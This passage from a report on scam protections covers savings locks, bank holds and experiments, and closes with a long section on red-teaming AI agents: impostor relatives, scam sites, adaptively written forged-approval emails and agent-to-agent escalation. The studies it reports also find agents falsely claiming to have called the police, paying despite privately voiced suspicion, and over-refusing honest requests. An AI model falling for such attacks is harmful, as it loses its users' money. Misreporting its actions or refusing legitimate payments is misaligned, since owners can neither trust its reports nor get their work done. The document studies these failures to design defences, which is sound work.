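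The police had issued 18 orders by the end of June 2026, the law's first full year. In the first half of 2026 alone, victims made the payment themselves in about 13,600 of the scams reported. The law treats an order as a last resort, so the small number may mean that gentler methods usually work. In the same half-year, the police and banks sent text messages to more than 9,180 victims, and the police estimate that this prevented S$99.5 million in losses. But such an estimate depends on guessing how much people would otherwise have lost, and the police probably never learned of some victims who needed an order.

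Most people have no say in advance about whether the police should be able to do this to them. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa* (2025), the MP supported the bill but proposed letting people opt out if they applied in person, went through counselling and waited 30 days. Those conditions would make it difficult for a scammer to rush someone into opting out, though a patient scammer, like the fake Musk, could presumably still get a victim through the process.

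### Holding a payment for a few days

Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's major retail banks have also watched for accounts that empty quickly. If an account contained at least S$50,000 and more than half of it has gone within 24 hours, they may reject an online payment or hold it for 24 hours, according to CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*.

These thresholds are easy to stay under. A scammer who knew them could have a victim with S$100,000 send S$50,000 on the first day and S$25,000 on the second, which would leave a balance too low for the rule to apply, though other fraud checks might catch him. The woman who sent S$2,000 at a time to the fake Musk would have triggered the rule only if her balance had been close to the minimum and she had sent many payments in a day.

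The rule also affects honest customers. The Association of Banks in Singapore warned in *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), before the rule took effect, that it might delay legitimate payments, and within weeks customers complained to *The Straits Times*. One wanted the banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts elsewhere, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore and Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* (2025). Banks do exempt some payments, and the regulator has been reviewing the rule, according to Fintech News Singapore. But scammers who learn of an exemption can tell victims to move the money by the exempt route first.

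The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (February 2026) acknowledged that "a substantial number of flagged transactions are ultimately legitimate" and that the 24-hour holds had already inconvenienced customers. It gave no figure, so "substantial" could mean a fifth of the flagged payments or nine-tenths, which would call for very different rules.

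British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have given them up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank has to tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges that result from it, but if the payment was genuine, it does not cover the loss from a failed house purchase or a postponed operation. British banks also have to reimburse most victims of authorised scam payments, up to £85,000, which gives them a strong reason to hold a payment when in doubt.

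### Trusted contacts and holds at American brokerages

In the United States, brokerages follow rules written by FINRA, an industry body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. FINRA's Rule 4512 requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account. The firm can call this person if it suspects exploitation or can't reach the customer, but the contact has no power over the account.

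FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) reports that 42% of investors in a 2024 survey said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. About half of the rest said they would be willing to. The survey doesn't show how often firms call these contacts or whether the calls stop any fraud. Singapore's Central Provident Fund began a similar service in the first half of 2026, in which the contact automatically receives copies of notices about important transactions, whether or not anyone at the fund is suspicious.

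Rule 2165 lets a brokerage place a temporary hold on a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes have an impairment that keeps them from protecting their own interests. The first hold can last up to 25 business days. If the firm has reported the matter to the authorities and still believes the customer is at risk, it can extend the hold by 30 business days, to 55. A state agency can ask for a longer hold.

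On 13 August 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve longer holds. The maximum would rise to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks, if the authorities need more time. A separate rule would let firms delay a payment by up to 10 business days for a customer of any age if they reasonably believe that fraud is involved (FINRA, 2026). A January draft had allowed only five. Firms could also call the trusted contact an "emergency contact", a term that FINRA hopes more customers will recognise. The changes need SEC approval, and the SEC had not yet published the filing for comment when FINRA announced it on 19 August.

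Brokerages told FINRA that a 55-day hold is often too short because state investigators haven't finished by then, and in some cases haven't answered the firm's requests for updates. This is a good reason to extend a hold on money that a scammer is after. But with a longer hold, a customer whose firm is mistaken could wait seven months for an agency that doesn't reply. The proposal limits this risk by requiring authorities to be involved before a firm can use the extra time.

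The proposed 10-day delay is a bigger change for most people, because it does not require any sign of old age or impairment. A firm could use it to warn a customer and give her time to call her grandson. Two weeks is a long time for someone with a real emergency, and the harm depends heavily on whether she has other money. A Singaporean under a restriction order can ask the police for living expenses. An American whose brokerage has held a single withdrawal may still have a bank account to live on, unless she needed the withdrawal to refill it.

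### Counting mistakes in both directions

Official figures on these protections mostly cover money locked, orders issued and losses averted, and very few cover the people a protection harmed. When the Singapore government proposed wider anti-scam powers in 2026, an opposition MP asked it to publish yearly figures on errors, appeals and how long false positives took to correct, according to *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill*. Such figures would be useful for payment holds too.

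A bank that counted only appeals would miss most of the harm from its holds, since customers who wait out a hold or give up on a purchase will rarely appeal. It could learn much more by contacting a random sample of the customers whose payments it held and asking them a month later what the money was for and what problems the delay caused. Some would still believe a scammer's story, so the bank would have to check at least some of the answers.

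Banks could also match their records of unlocked savings against police scam reports to estimate how often scammers get locks opened. If 1,000 customers unlocked their money in a month and 20 of them reported within the next few weeks that a scammer had told them to do so, at least 2% of the releases were false. The real share would be higher, since some victims never report and others take years to find out. This share is q in the earlier release rule, where the worked example had to use an invented 30%.

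To find out whether the lock itself reduces losses, a bank could invite a randomly chosen group of customers to use it, then compare losses among everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with losses among customers it didn't invite. The two groups would be equally careful on average, so a difference in losses would be due to the invitation. The trial would need to be large, because about 5% of reported scams in Singapore cost the victim S$100,000 or more, and a few such losses could easily hide the lock's effect on everyone else.

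## Experiments with people on urgency, warnings and locked savings

Experiments that randomly assign people to different conditions can help estimate how a warning or a lock changes what people do. Bank records can't show what a victim would have done without one. However, experimenters usually have to work with small sums and mild emergencies.

### Strong emotion and misleading offers

Scammers who invent emergencies try to frighten their victims. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2018) tested whether strong emotion makes people easier to mislead. They had 116 adults aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 play a rigged reaction-time game for money. In one version, players lost a fairly large sum, such as $5, early in each round and then gradually won money to the sound of clapping. In another, they won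 early and then gradually lost money to boos and buzzers. A third version kept players calm, with tiny sums and no sounds.

After each of eight rounds, players looked at an advertisement that the FTC had designated misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. Players who had become excited or upset rated themselves about half a point more likely to buy the product, on a seven-point scale, than calm players did. But they didn't believe the advertisements significantly more. If emergencies work the same way, a frightened grandmother may doubt the caller's story as much as she would on a calm day and still be more willing to pay. An agent that asked only whether she believed the story could miss that change in willingness.

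The half-point difference comes from the 139 players who reacted to the game as intended. Only a little over half of the players in the two emotional versions reacted that way. Analyzing only these players undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, since people who get upset or excited over a rigged game may also be more eager to buy things. When Kircanski and colleagues included everyone, the effect was weaker. The players also spent no money and only said what they would buy if cost didn't matter.

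The older players were more willing to buy in every version, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for mental speed. An early announcement by the FINRA Foundation, which helped fund the work, reported that emotion had a significant effect only on older adults. The published paper found no significant difference in this effect between the age groups. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is similar in size in both.

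*The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* tested something closer to a false emergency. Younger and older adults judged emotional pleas, some from murderers who were lying, and could donate money. The older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and people more inclined to believe gave more to the liars. Yet both age groups gave the liars similar amounts, about $31. The researchers suggest that something else, such as support from friends and family, may protect older people's money.

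Other research on age is also inconsistent. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) finds no consensus that older adults are more vulnerable, and *Older and wiser* (Mueller, Wood and colleagues) describes earlier results as inconsistent. An agent therefore has little reason to disbelieve a 76-year-old user's story because of her age, but it may have reason to check more carefully if she has more to lose, as older victims in Singapore did on average.

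The evidence on urgency is weaker than the evidence on emotion. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) reports that time pressure was the clearest sign that someone would pay a job scammer. But this is a correlation in self-reported data, and scammers may press hardest when a victim is already close to paying. Kircanski and colleagues gave every player the same 15 seconds to answer each question, so their experiment can't show how time pressure affects people.

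### Warnings and the payments they stop

Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, ran a much larger experiment. They asked British adults to decide whether to make three payments in a simulated banking app: an invoice for kitchen remodelling, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was a scam that a careful reader could spot. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the scam, and 8,958 of them completed all three tasks.

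The researchers randomly varied the app. Some versions added warnings about how much the user could lose, and others added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Half of the versions showed warnings mainly on payments the app rated as risky.

| Version of the app | Scam payments made | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
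| Standard warnings and buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard warnings, loss warnings and buttons | 8% | About 37% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, and buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made the most difference. Loss warnings alone reduced scam payments by about a fifth and had no significant effect on people who encountered the scam last, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention to warnings. The buttons still worked on the third payment. They worked particularly well for people aged 55 and over, whose scam payments fell by about 16 percentage points.

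But the buttons also put people off genuine payments. The version that stopped the most scams reduced scam payments by 18 percentage points and genuine ones by 7. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the share of payments that are scams, which was one in three in the experiment. If it were one in a thousand and the effects stayed the same, people would abandon nearly 390 genuine payments for every scam payment the app prevented.

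Requests to open a lock early probably include a much larger share of scams than ordinary payments do. Under the earlier release rule, a false release cost $40,000 and a false refusal $5,000. At those costs, buttons with these effects would be worth having if more than about 5% of requests were false. The true threshold may be lower, because someone who saves a payment for later can still make it, and the delay usually costs her less than a refusal. Akesson and colleagues also think they may have overstated the harm to genuine payments, since they told participants at the start that some requests might not be legitimate. Even with the standard app, people failed to make 43% of the genuine payments.

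The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review by the consultancy Axiom Economics, likewise favours warnings aimed at risky payments, partly because people stop noticing warnings they see all the time. According to the review, relatively little research has examined whether such measures work outside experiments.

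Scams make up a tiny share of real payments and many go undetected, so Akesson and colleagues estimate that a trial in a live app might need many millions of payments. *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (2023) registers a plan by researchers at Peking University and Hong Kong University for a randomised trial on a major Chinese payment platform, which could provide that many. In Ireland, Gulesci and central bank researchers registered a smaller online trial, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (2024). They planned to show 3,000 people general tips, tips about the particular scam, a visual warning or nothing extra, and to count scam and genuine payments separately. The registry entry gives no results.

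Banks have figures from real payments, but these are hard to interpret. National Australia Bank's customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in November and December 2024 after its app warned them of a possible scam, according to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments*. The total may include genuine payments that the warning scared customers out of making, and Black Friday purchases that they would have abandoned without it. The bank could separate these effects by withholding the warning from a random sample of customers, but some of them would then lose money to scams the bank had suspected.

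None of these trials made anyone wait. Participants in the British experiment could choose to postpone a payment, whereas the 48-hour rule in the earlier example delays the payment even if the user is certain. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* lists cooling-off periods among the measures that researchers should test in randomised experiments.

### People who have been told what to say

The British participants had no scammer on the phone telling them to ignore the warnings. The versions of the app that rated payments by risk also asked for more information about each payment, but participants had no reason to lie. Scammers coached people to answer falsely in many of the cases reported earlier, but no one did this in any of the payment trials described here.

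In research with scam victims, the British consumer organisation Which? found that scammers' two main tactics were urgency and coaching people past their bank's warnings. Victims often questioned the scammer or tried to check the story, but once they believed it, they found the fraud very hard to detect. A button for calling the bank may do little for someone who thinks the bank's staff are under investigation. The fall in scam payments from 22% to 4% therefore probably overstates the benefit for coached victims, though nobody can tell from this experiment by how much.

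Experiments on telephone scams have a similar limit. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings with blind and sighted people, but the simulated scam stopped when the caller asked them to press a key. The researchers say they can't tell whether the warnings would keep people from giving up their details later in a call.

*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment with a longer call, in which the caller says there are bank accounts in the victim's name, claims to be recording for an investigation and asks for her balance. One group of participants got no alert, a second got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw an AI system's continuous predictions of what the caller would say next.

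Predictions like these might help a coached victim. If her agent tells her the caller will soon ask her to keep the matter secret, and he does, she has a reason to trust the agent over him. But participants in this experiment watched the call on video, so the caller hadn't spent an hour winning their trust.

### Savings accounts that are hard to leave

Economists have tested locked accounts as a way to help people save. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that held their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The locked account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28%) opened it.

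After a year, the average savings of everyone offered the account, including those who turned it down, had grown by 411 pesos more than the control group's. The difference was about $8, or roughly 81% of what clients had at the start. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Average savings also didn't grow significantly more than in a third group, whose members got a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. But clients offered the lock were more likely than those in either other group to have increased their savings at all. Half of the locked accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2.

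The lock had a strict exception clause. Clients had to produce a hospital bill for a medical emergency, a death certificate for a death in the family, or papers from a local official if they were moving out of the area. Nobody used any of these exceptions in the first six months.

That doesn't show that the clause worked well, because there were so few accounts. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 owners made 100 requests a year. At that rate, 202 clients would make about one request in six months, so it wouldn't be surprising if they made none. Many of the accounts also held too little money to be worth a trip to the bank.

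Requiring a hospital bill is a good safeguard against a client who is tempted to spend his school-fee money on a party. It is a weaker safeguard against a scammer who can forge a bill, and a real patient may not have one yet. Ashraf and colleagues also noticed that clients saving towards a fixed amount could unlock their savings by borrowing the rest from a friend for five minutes. They found no sign that anyone did, but a scammer could lend a victim the missing money to unlock the savings.

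In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019) tested how strict people want a lock on their savings to be. In their first experiment, 495 American adults divided $50, $100 or $500 between a free account and one locked until a date they chose. When both accounts paid 22% interest, people locked 39% of the money if early withdrawal carried a 10% penalty, 45% if the penalty was 20%, and 56% if they couldn't withdraw early. When the locked account paid 23%, they locked about 60% however strict the lock was.

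A second experiment, in which 550 people had $100 each, included a lock with an emergency exception. To withdraw early, participants had to type "I attest that I have a financial emergency." Nobody checked the claim, and the website accepted any text. People put 45% of their money behind this lock, compared with 54% behind one they couldn't open early.

Beshears and colleagues had hoped the exception would make the lock more attractive, but they suggest that lying about an emergency was too easy for the lock to be much of a commitment. They also randomly overrode some people's choices and put all of those people's money in the free account. When the lock had an emergency exception, people who got the lock they had chosen kept about as much money in their accounts as those whose choices were overridden. The stricter locks did reduce withdrawals.

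These participants locked away more money, not less, when they couldn't reach it in an emergency. However, they were deciding how much of a $100 windfall to lock away for about six months, and few people would have to postpone an operation because they couldn't reach $100. Someone deciding whether to lock most of her retirement savings might care much more about being able to withdraw them in an emergency.

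People can also choose locks that are too strict for them. In another Philippine trial, *When Commitment Fails*, clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. The account raised average savings about three times as much as a conventional withdrawal lock did, but 55% of clients defaulted and had to pay the penalty.

### Joining the two kinds of experiment

These savings experiments studied people's own temptations, so the typed declaration only had to deter people who knew they had no emergency. The economists treated pressure from other people mostly as another possible reason for wanting a locked account, one they needed to rule out. Beshears and colleagues argue that their participants were unlikely to be hiding money from relatives, since even the unrestricted account was hard for others to see. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that married women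 were more likely than single women to want the lock, as they might have been if they wanted to protect money from their husbands.

Someone worried about scammers or a dishonest nephew locks her savings to keep the money from other people. The scam experiments study deception, but their participants had not locked their money beforehand. Neither these experiments nor those on locked savings show how well an exception clause works when the saver sincerely asks to use it because somebody has lied to her.

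An experiment could test this by giving $100 each to adults over 65 for three months and pairing them with partners they talk to every week. Each participant would choose how much of the money to lock. As in the experiment by Beshears and colleagues, a random draw would then determine who got the lock they wanted. Cautious people are more likely to use locks, so the experiment would compare people who asked for a lock and got one with people who asked but didn't get one.

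The researchers would also randomly assign each lock's exception clause. Some locks would have no exception, and others would open after a typed declaration. A third kind would open only after someone called the partner on a number exchanged at the start, and a fourth would require the same call but release at most $20.

Each participant would later get two requests, weeks apart and in random order. In the genuine one, the partner would need $20 within a day to avoid losing a larger bonus. In the false one, an impostor would tell a similar story and ask for as much as he could get. With half of the participants, he would also answer any questions and give a reason not to call the partner, such as a broken phone.

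The researchers would record how much people locked, how much the impostor got, and how often a partner's genuine request failed or came through too late. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between false payment rates of 22% and 12%, they would need about 220 people per group. Four kinds of lock and a group denied the lock they had asked for, each with and without coaching, would make ten groups, or about 2,200 people. That is a quarter of the number who completed the British payment experiment. The researchers would have to recruit more than 2,200, because some people wouldn't want a lock.

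Participants would have to agree at the start that some messages might be false, and the researchers would refund whatever the impostor took. The warning would make people more suspicious than usual, although some of that suspicion might wear off over three months. Telephoning a 76-year-old with a false story about her grandson would be cruel, so the experiment would probably understate how hard a real scam is to resist.

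Its results could still replace some of the invented figures in the release rule, such as the assumption that the check catches 80% of fabricated emergencies. If calls to the partner caught 80% of false requests from uncoached participants but only 60% from coached ones, the check would fall below the 74% it needed to be worth having without a cap.

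## Experiments with AI agents that meet scams and false claims

Because frightening people with false stories would be unethical, researchers test the stories on AI agents, which they can do repeatedly. Several groups did this in 2026, using simulated accounts so that nobody lost any money. In some tests, someone posing as a relative messages the agent. In others, the agent lands on a scam website or reads a deceptive email. Every model fell for some of the deceptions, but the rates varied enormously between tests.

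### A false relative messages the agent

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains the test closest to a fabricated family emergency. The researchers gave an agent control of a simulated device with more than 30 apps, including payment apps and a contact list. Another AI model messaged the agent while posing as someone the user trusted, such as a parent. An attack succeeded if the agent lost money or gave away sensitive information. The researchers wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists.

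In one task, a scammer posing as a relative says that the user's father is in hospital and makes a series of requests for money, none above $500, that total about $1,500. The 48-hour rule in the earlier example covers only payments of more than $1,000 to a new payee, so the agent could make all of these payments immediately, and the scammer wouldn't need the medical exception. He et al. describe a recurring failure in which agents judge each request separately and lose track of the total.

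| Model | Attacks that succeeded, Chinese tasks | Attacks that succeeded, English tasks | Suspicious claims the agent checked, Chinese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 15.3% |
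| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 9.9% |

Without extra safety instructions, the models' success rates ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% in Chinese and from 38.8% to 94.4% in English. GPT-5.4 did much worse in English than in Chinese, while Gemini 3.1 did better. The two sets of tasks use different apps, characters and social customs, so the language itself may not explain these differences. An agent that resists most scams in one setting may still protect people poorly in another.

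### Few agents check the story

In half of the tasks, the agent could contact the relative through a separate channel and hear that there was no emergency. The agents seldom used such checks. On the Chinese tasks, they verified about 14.5% of suspicious claims on average, and even DeepSeek v4, which checked the most, fell for three in four attacks.

In another quarter of the tasks nobody in the family could be reached, and in the last quarter accomplices answered and confirmed the lie. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no working channel for checking the claim. He and colleagues take this as evidence that access to such channels is the main defence. They may well be right, but in those tasks the attacker also knew more about the family and made more requests, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each change.

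The accomplices made some of the agents that did check more confident about paying. These agents contacted a family member, heard the story confirmed, and then paid. April Richardson, the carer who invented a cancer nurse to vouch for her, deceived her client's husband in much the same way.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 resisted most attacks on the Chinese tasks but checked very little, which suggests they were just reluctant to pay. To measure the downside of this caution, He and colleagues also had real contacts make honest requests, and GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them. Adding safety instructions cut successful attacks on the Chinese tasks from 18.1% to 0.6%, but refusals of honest requests rose to 55%.

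The earlier release rule gives a rough idea of whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose again that 30% of requests are false, a false release costs $40,000 and a false refusal costs $5,000. An agent with GPT-5.4's error rates on the Chinese tasks would cost its owner about $3,750 per request, slightly more than an agent that refused everything. The safety instructions would reduce this to about $2,000. But with the English attack rate of 16.3% and the same refusal rate, the cost would be about $3,880, again more than refusing everything. These estimates overstate the losses in the test itself, where most successful attacks took far less than $40,000.

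Most of the other models had the opposite fault. They carried out more than 86% of honest requests but verified fewer than 28% first, and would presumably have carried out many dishonest ones too. He and colleagues tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-8B, to tell honest requests from dishonest ones by rewarding it for checking claims during thousands of simulated exchanges. Attacks on the Chinese tasks then succeeded 38.8% of the time, down from 84.3%, and the model refused only 5% of honest requests. Despite this improvement, the model would still cost about $4,800 per request at the stakes in the example above, because false releases are so expensive.

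Agents also reported doing things they hadn't done. One wrote that it had called the police when it hadn't. Safety instructions increased GLM-5's false reports from 187 to 221 over the Chinese tasks, but slightly reduced GPT-5.4's. If an agent tells its owner that it called the clinic and the clinic confirmed the bill, the owner needs a record of the call.

### Reading a spending limit as permission

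In other experiments, agents encounter a scam while doing an ordinary task. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites so that an agent could use them safely, along with 53 legitimate websites for comparison. The agent started on the site with a request such as booking a rental or buying a course. Each scam site showed some sign of the fraud before the final step, such as the payment. About half of the original pages already contained at least part of that sign, and the researchers added it to the others.

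The scams deceived GPT-5.6 Luna in 11% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash in 18%, Kimi K3 in 23%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%. All six completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the lower rates weren't just a result of models refusing to act.

Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment and 2% of those that sought credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They were more careful with what a thief needs to break into an account than with payments they could make themselves. Singapore's Money Lock has a similar weakness.

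In 45% of the runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent had named a specific risk beforehand. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner, which the site said wouldn't count towards the rent, and then paid it. Often the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning and not in the comments it wrote alongside its actions, so a relative who read only those comments would have had no reason to intervene.

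The agents' explanations bear on exception clauses. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a rental for no more than $200, and the site requires a $150 payment to a stranger. An agent might reason that the user has already approved the payment because it is within the limit, or that she approved a rental and a maximum price but never agreed to pay a stranger. Wu, Liu and colleagues found both readings. In 317 of 354 runs in which an agent expressed concern but went ahead anyway, it cited the user's request as its reason. Among 1,700 runs in which an agent stopped and gave a warning, it often noted that the request didn't cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

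An agent could misread "except in a medical emergency" in the same way, as advance approval for anything somebody calls medical. It could also take a $5,000 cap on emergency payments to mean the owner is happy to lose $5,000. But the agents' stated reasons may not be what caused their decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues found no clear sign that agents with an explicit budget were more likely to proceed after raising a concern, so there is no good evidence that a cap makes an agent more willing to pay. The owner can still reduce the ambiguity by saying that the cap is a maximum and doesn't approve any particular payment.

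### What one sentence of warning does

Wu, Liu and colleagues repeated the tasks on three of the models with one sentence added to the request, in which the user mentioned that some websites might be scams and asked the agent to check before paying or sharing details. The rate at which agents were deceived fell by 24 percentage points, and on payment tasks it fell from 34% to 2%. The agents still completed 154 of 159 legitimate tasks, a drop of only 3 percentage points.

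At the costs used earlier, this warning would be worth adding if more than about 1.5% of payments were scams. For the warning buttons in the British banking experiment, the threshold was about 5%, so by this measure the agents responded to a warning more usefully than people did. However, the two experiments used very different scams, and the British participants had no obvious fraud notice on the page.

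The agents could apparently spot most of these scams. When the researchers asked them whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made little difference overall. They stopped in 77 runs where they had previously gone ahead, and went ahead in 61 where they had previously stopped.

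A warning to look carefully helps only when the scam contains a sign of fraud. The researchers put one on every scam site, but a well-told story about a grandson in hospital may contain none. The agent would then have to check other sources, which agents rarely did. The researchers told Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash that they could consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs.

ScamWorld also excludes phone calls and private messages, through which most family-emergency scams arrive. It is therefore better evidence of how an agent would respond to a fake clinic's payment page than to the scammer who sent the user there.

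### Agents that see the danger and carry on

Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found an even wider gap between suspicion and action. They gave four models a user's personal details, including a Social Security number, a payment card and a password, and sent the models to 91 scam sites. With no guidance about privacy, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted critical details in 54.5% of sessions, GPT-5 mini in 61.0%, Llama 4 Scout in 82.3% and Gemini 3 Flash in 93.1%.

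Roy and colleagues then told the agents to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe. This cut the average from 72.7% to 49.4%, but Llama 4 Scout barely improved. Even with this instruction, agents that had described a site as suspicious still submitted critical details in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% when they had voiced no suspicion. In one session, Llama 4 Scout submitted the Social Security number and card details, and ended by saying that the website was probably a scam.

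These rates are much higher than the 2% in ScamWorld for scams that sought credentials and similar details. The ScamWorld models are newer, and three of them are later versions from the same families (Claude Haiku, GPT and Gemini Flash). But the sites, the instructions and the information the agents had also differed, and nobody has run both sets of models on the same sites. The models may have improved greatly, or much of the difference may come from the tests.

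Both studies are evidence against designing an agent to pay unless it becomes suspicious. Roy and colleagues recommend intercepting the submission with a check that the agent's reasoning can't override. The owner of a lock could similarly have the bank enforce the limit.

### Forged approval

A scammer can also lie to an agent about what its user has approved. In one experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the user asked an email assistant only to read or summarise messages, but the assistant's general instructions included something like an exception clause, which allowed it to act when appropriate, for instance if the user had authorised it. The attacker therefore had to convince the assistant that the user had given such approval.

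Ordinary emails that falsely claimed authority got the assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send a message in only 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the emails and revise them whenever they failed. It had the assistant's instructions and could try up to 15 times in each of three separate series. These adaptive attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases.

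An agent can therefore look almost perfectly safe against a fixed list of scams and still fail against an attacker who learns. The 96.7% figure comes from a strict test, which counted a scenario as a failure if any one of up to 45 emails worked. A real agent might become more cautious after rejecting several versions of the same story, and its owner's bank might notice too. But a scammer who targets many people can learn from each attempt, and the next person's agent may see only the version that works.

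The researchers also tried the most successful emails on other models without adapting them. Gemini 3 Pro fell for them in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

Purely persuasive appeals did less well. In a second experiment, the attacker was supposed to argue only from values, for instance by describing the harm that would follow if the assistant did nothing, and to invent no approval. These appeals rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 79% of cases against GPT-5.2, but some of the successful emails broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't regard the 79% as a firm measurement.

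A scammer could combine the two methods in a false emergency by describing a terrible consequence and saying that the grandmother has already agreed to pay. If her approval is enough to trigger the exception, the agent needs a reliable way to know that it came from her. If a description of harm is enough, the scammer doesn't need to forge her approval.

Security filters may not help much. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two programs that screen messages for prompt injection, using pairs of emails that were identical except for a clause falsely claiming authority. The programs did about as well as chance at telling the emails in each pair apart. They look for hidden commands, not for false statements that the user has approved something.

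### Earlier cooperation

An attacker can also exploit a real approval by asking for more than it covers. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), a second agent agreed to help a deceptive agent with a limited task, and the deceptive agent then asked it to go beyond that task. The second agent tried to take the unauthorised step in 43.3% of cases. The rate rose to 96.7% when the deceptive agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to follow through, although the agreement and the permissions were the same in both versions.

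Boots used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional document tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a stronger agent that handles payments. But the pattern is familiar from scams against people. A caller who has obtained $500 from an agent for a hospital deposit can argue that the agent has already accepted that the emergency is real and should now pay for the operation.

In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, users gave agents a limited task, and someone later asked for something outside it. Agents agreed to this improper request less often when they had already handled several proper ones. The rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Knowing what the user normally wants apparently made the unusual request easier to recognise.

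But the people who made the proper requests in that test did not plan to exploit them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker could shape the history first and escalate later. An agent that had learned from Richardson's weekly payments might have concluded that paying her was normal.

### Urgency

Scammers hurry people, but the evidence that this works on AI agents is mixed. Roy and colleagues built pairs of scam sites that differed only in whether they contained urgency cues such as countdown timers. Agents leaked slightly less on the urgent sites, by 4.1 percentage points, but the difference was not significant.

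In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of pressure on web agents, all running on GPT-4o, a much older model. Urgency was the least effective on average, succeeding in 62.6% of tasks, compared with 75.8% for messages that seemed to come from a trusted source. The software around the model evidently matters too, since urgency worked 43% of the time on one agent program and 83% on another.

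A countdown timer doesn't simulate a medical emergency well, though, because it gives the agent a deadline but little reason to meet it. A message that a child will miss an operation adds a claim about what will happen if the agent waits, and if the claim is true, it is a very good reason to pay. An agent may pay because it believes the claim, without anything like panic. The timer experiments don't test this, but the harm-from-inaction appeals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried come closer.

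Urgency also leaves less time for evidence to appear. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) makes this point about fake disaster charities, which ask for money before anyone can investigate them. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models documents containing false claims and asked whether to include each document in a summary for the user. The models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. For fake charities, the average was 99.5%.

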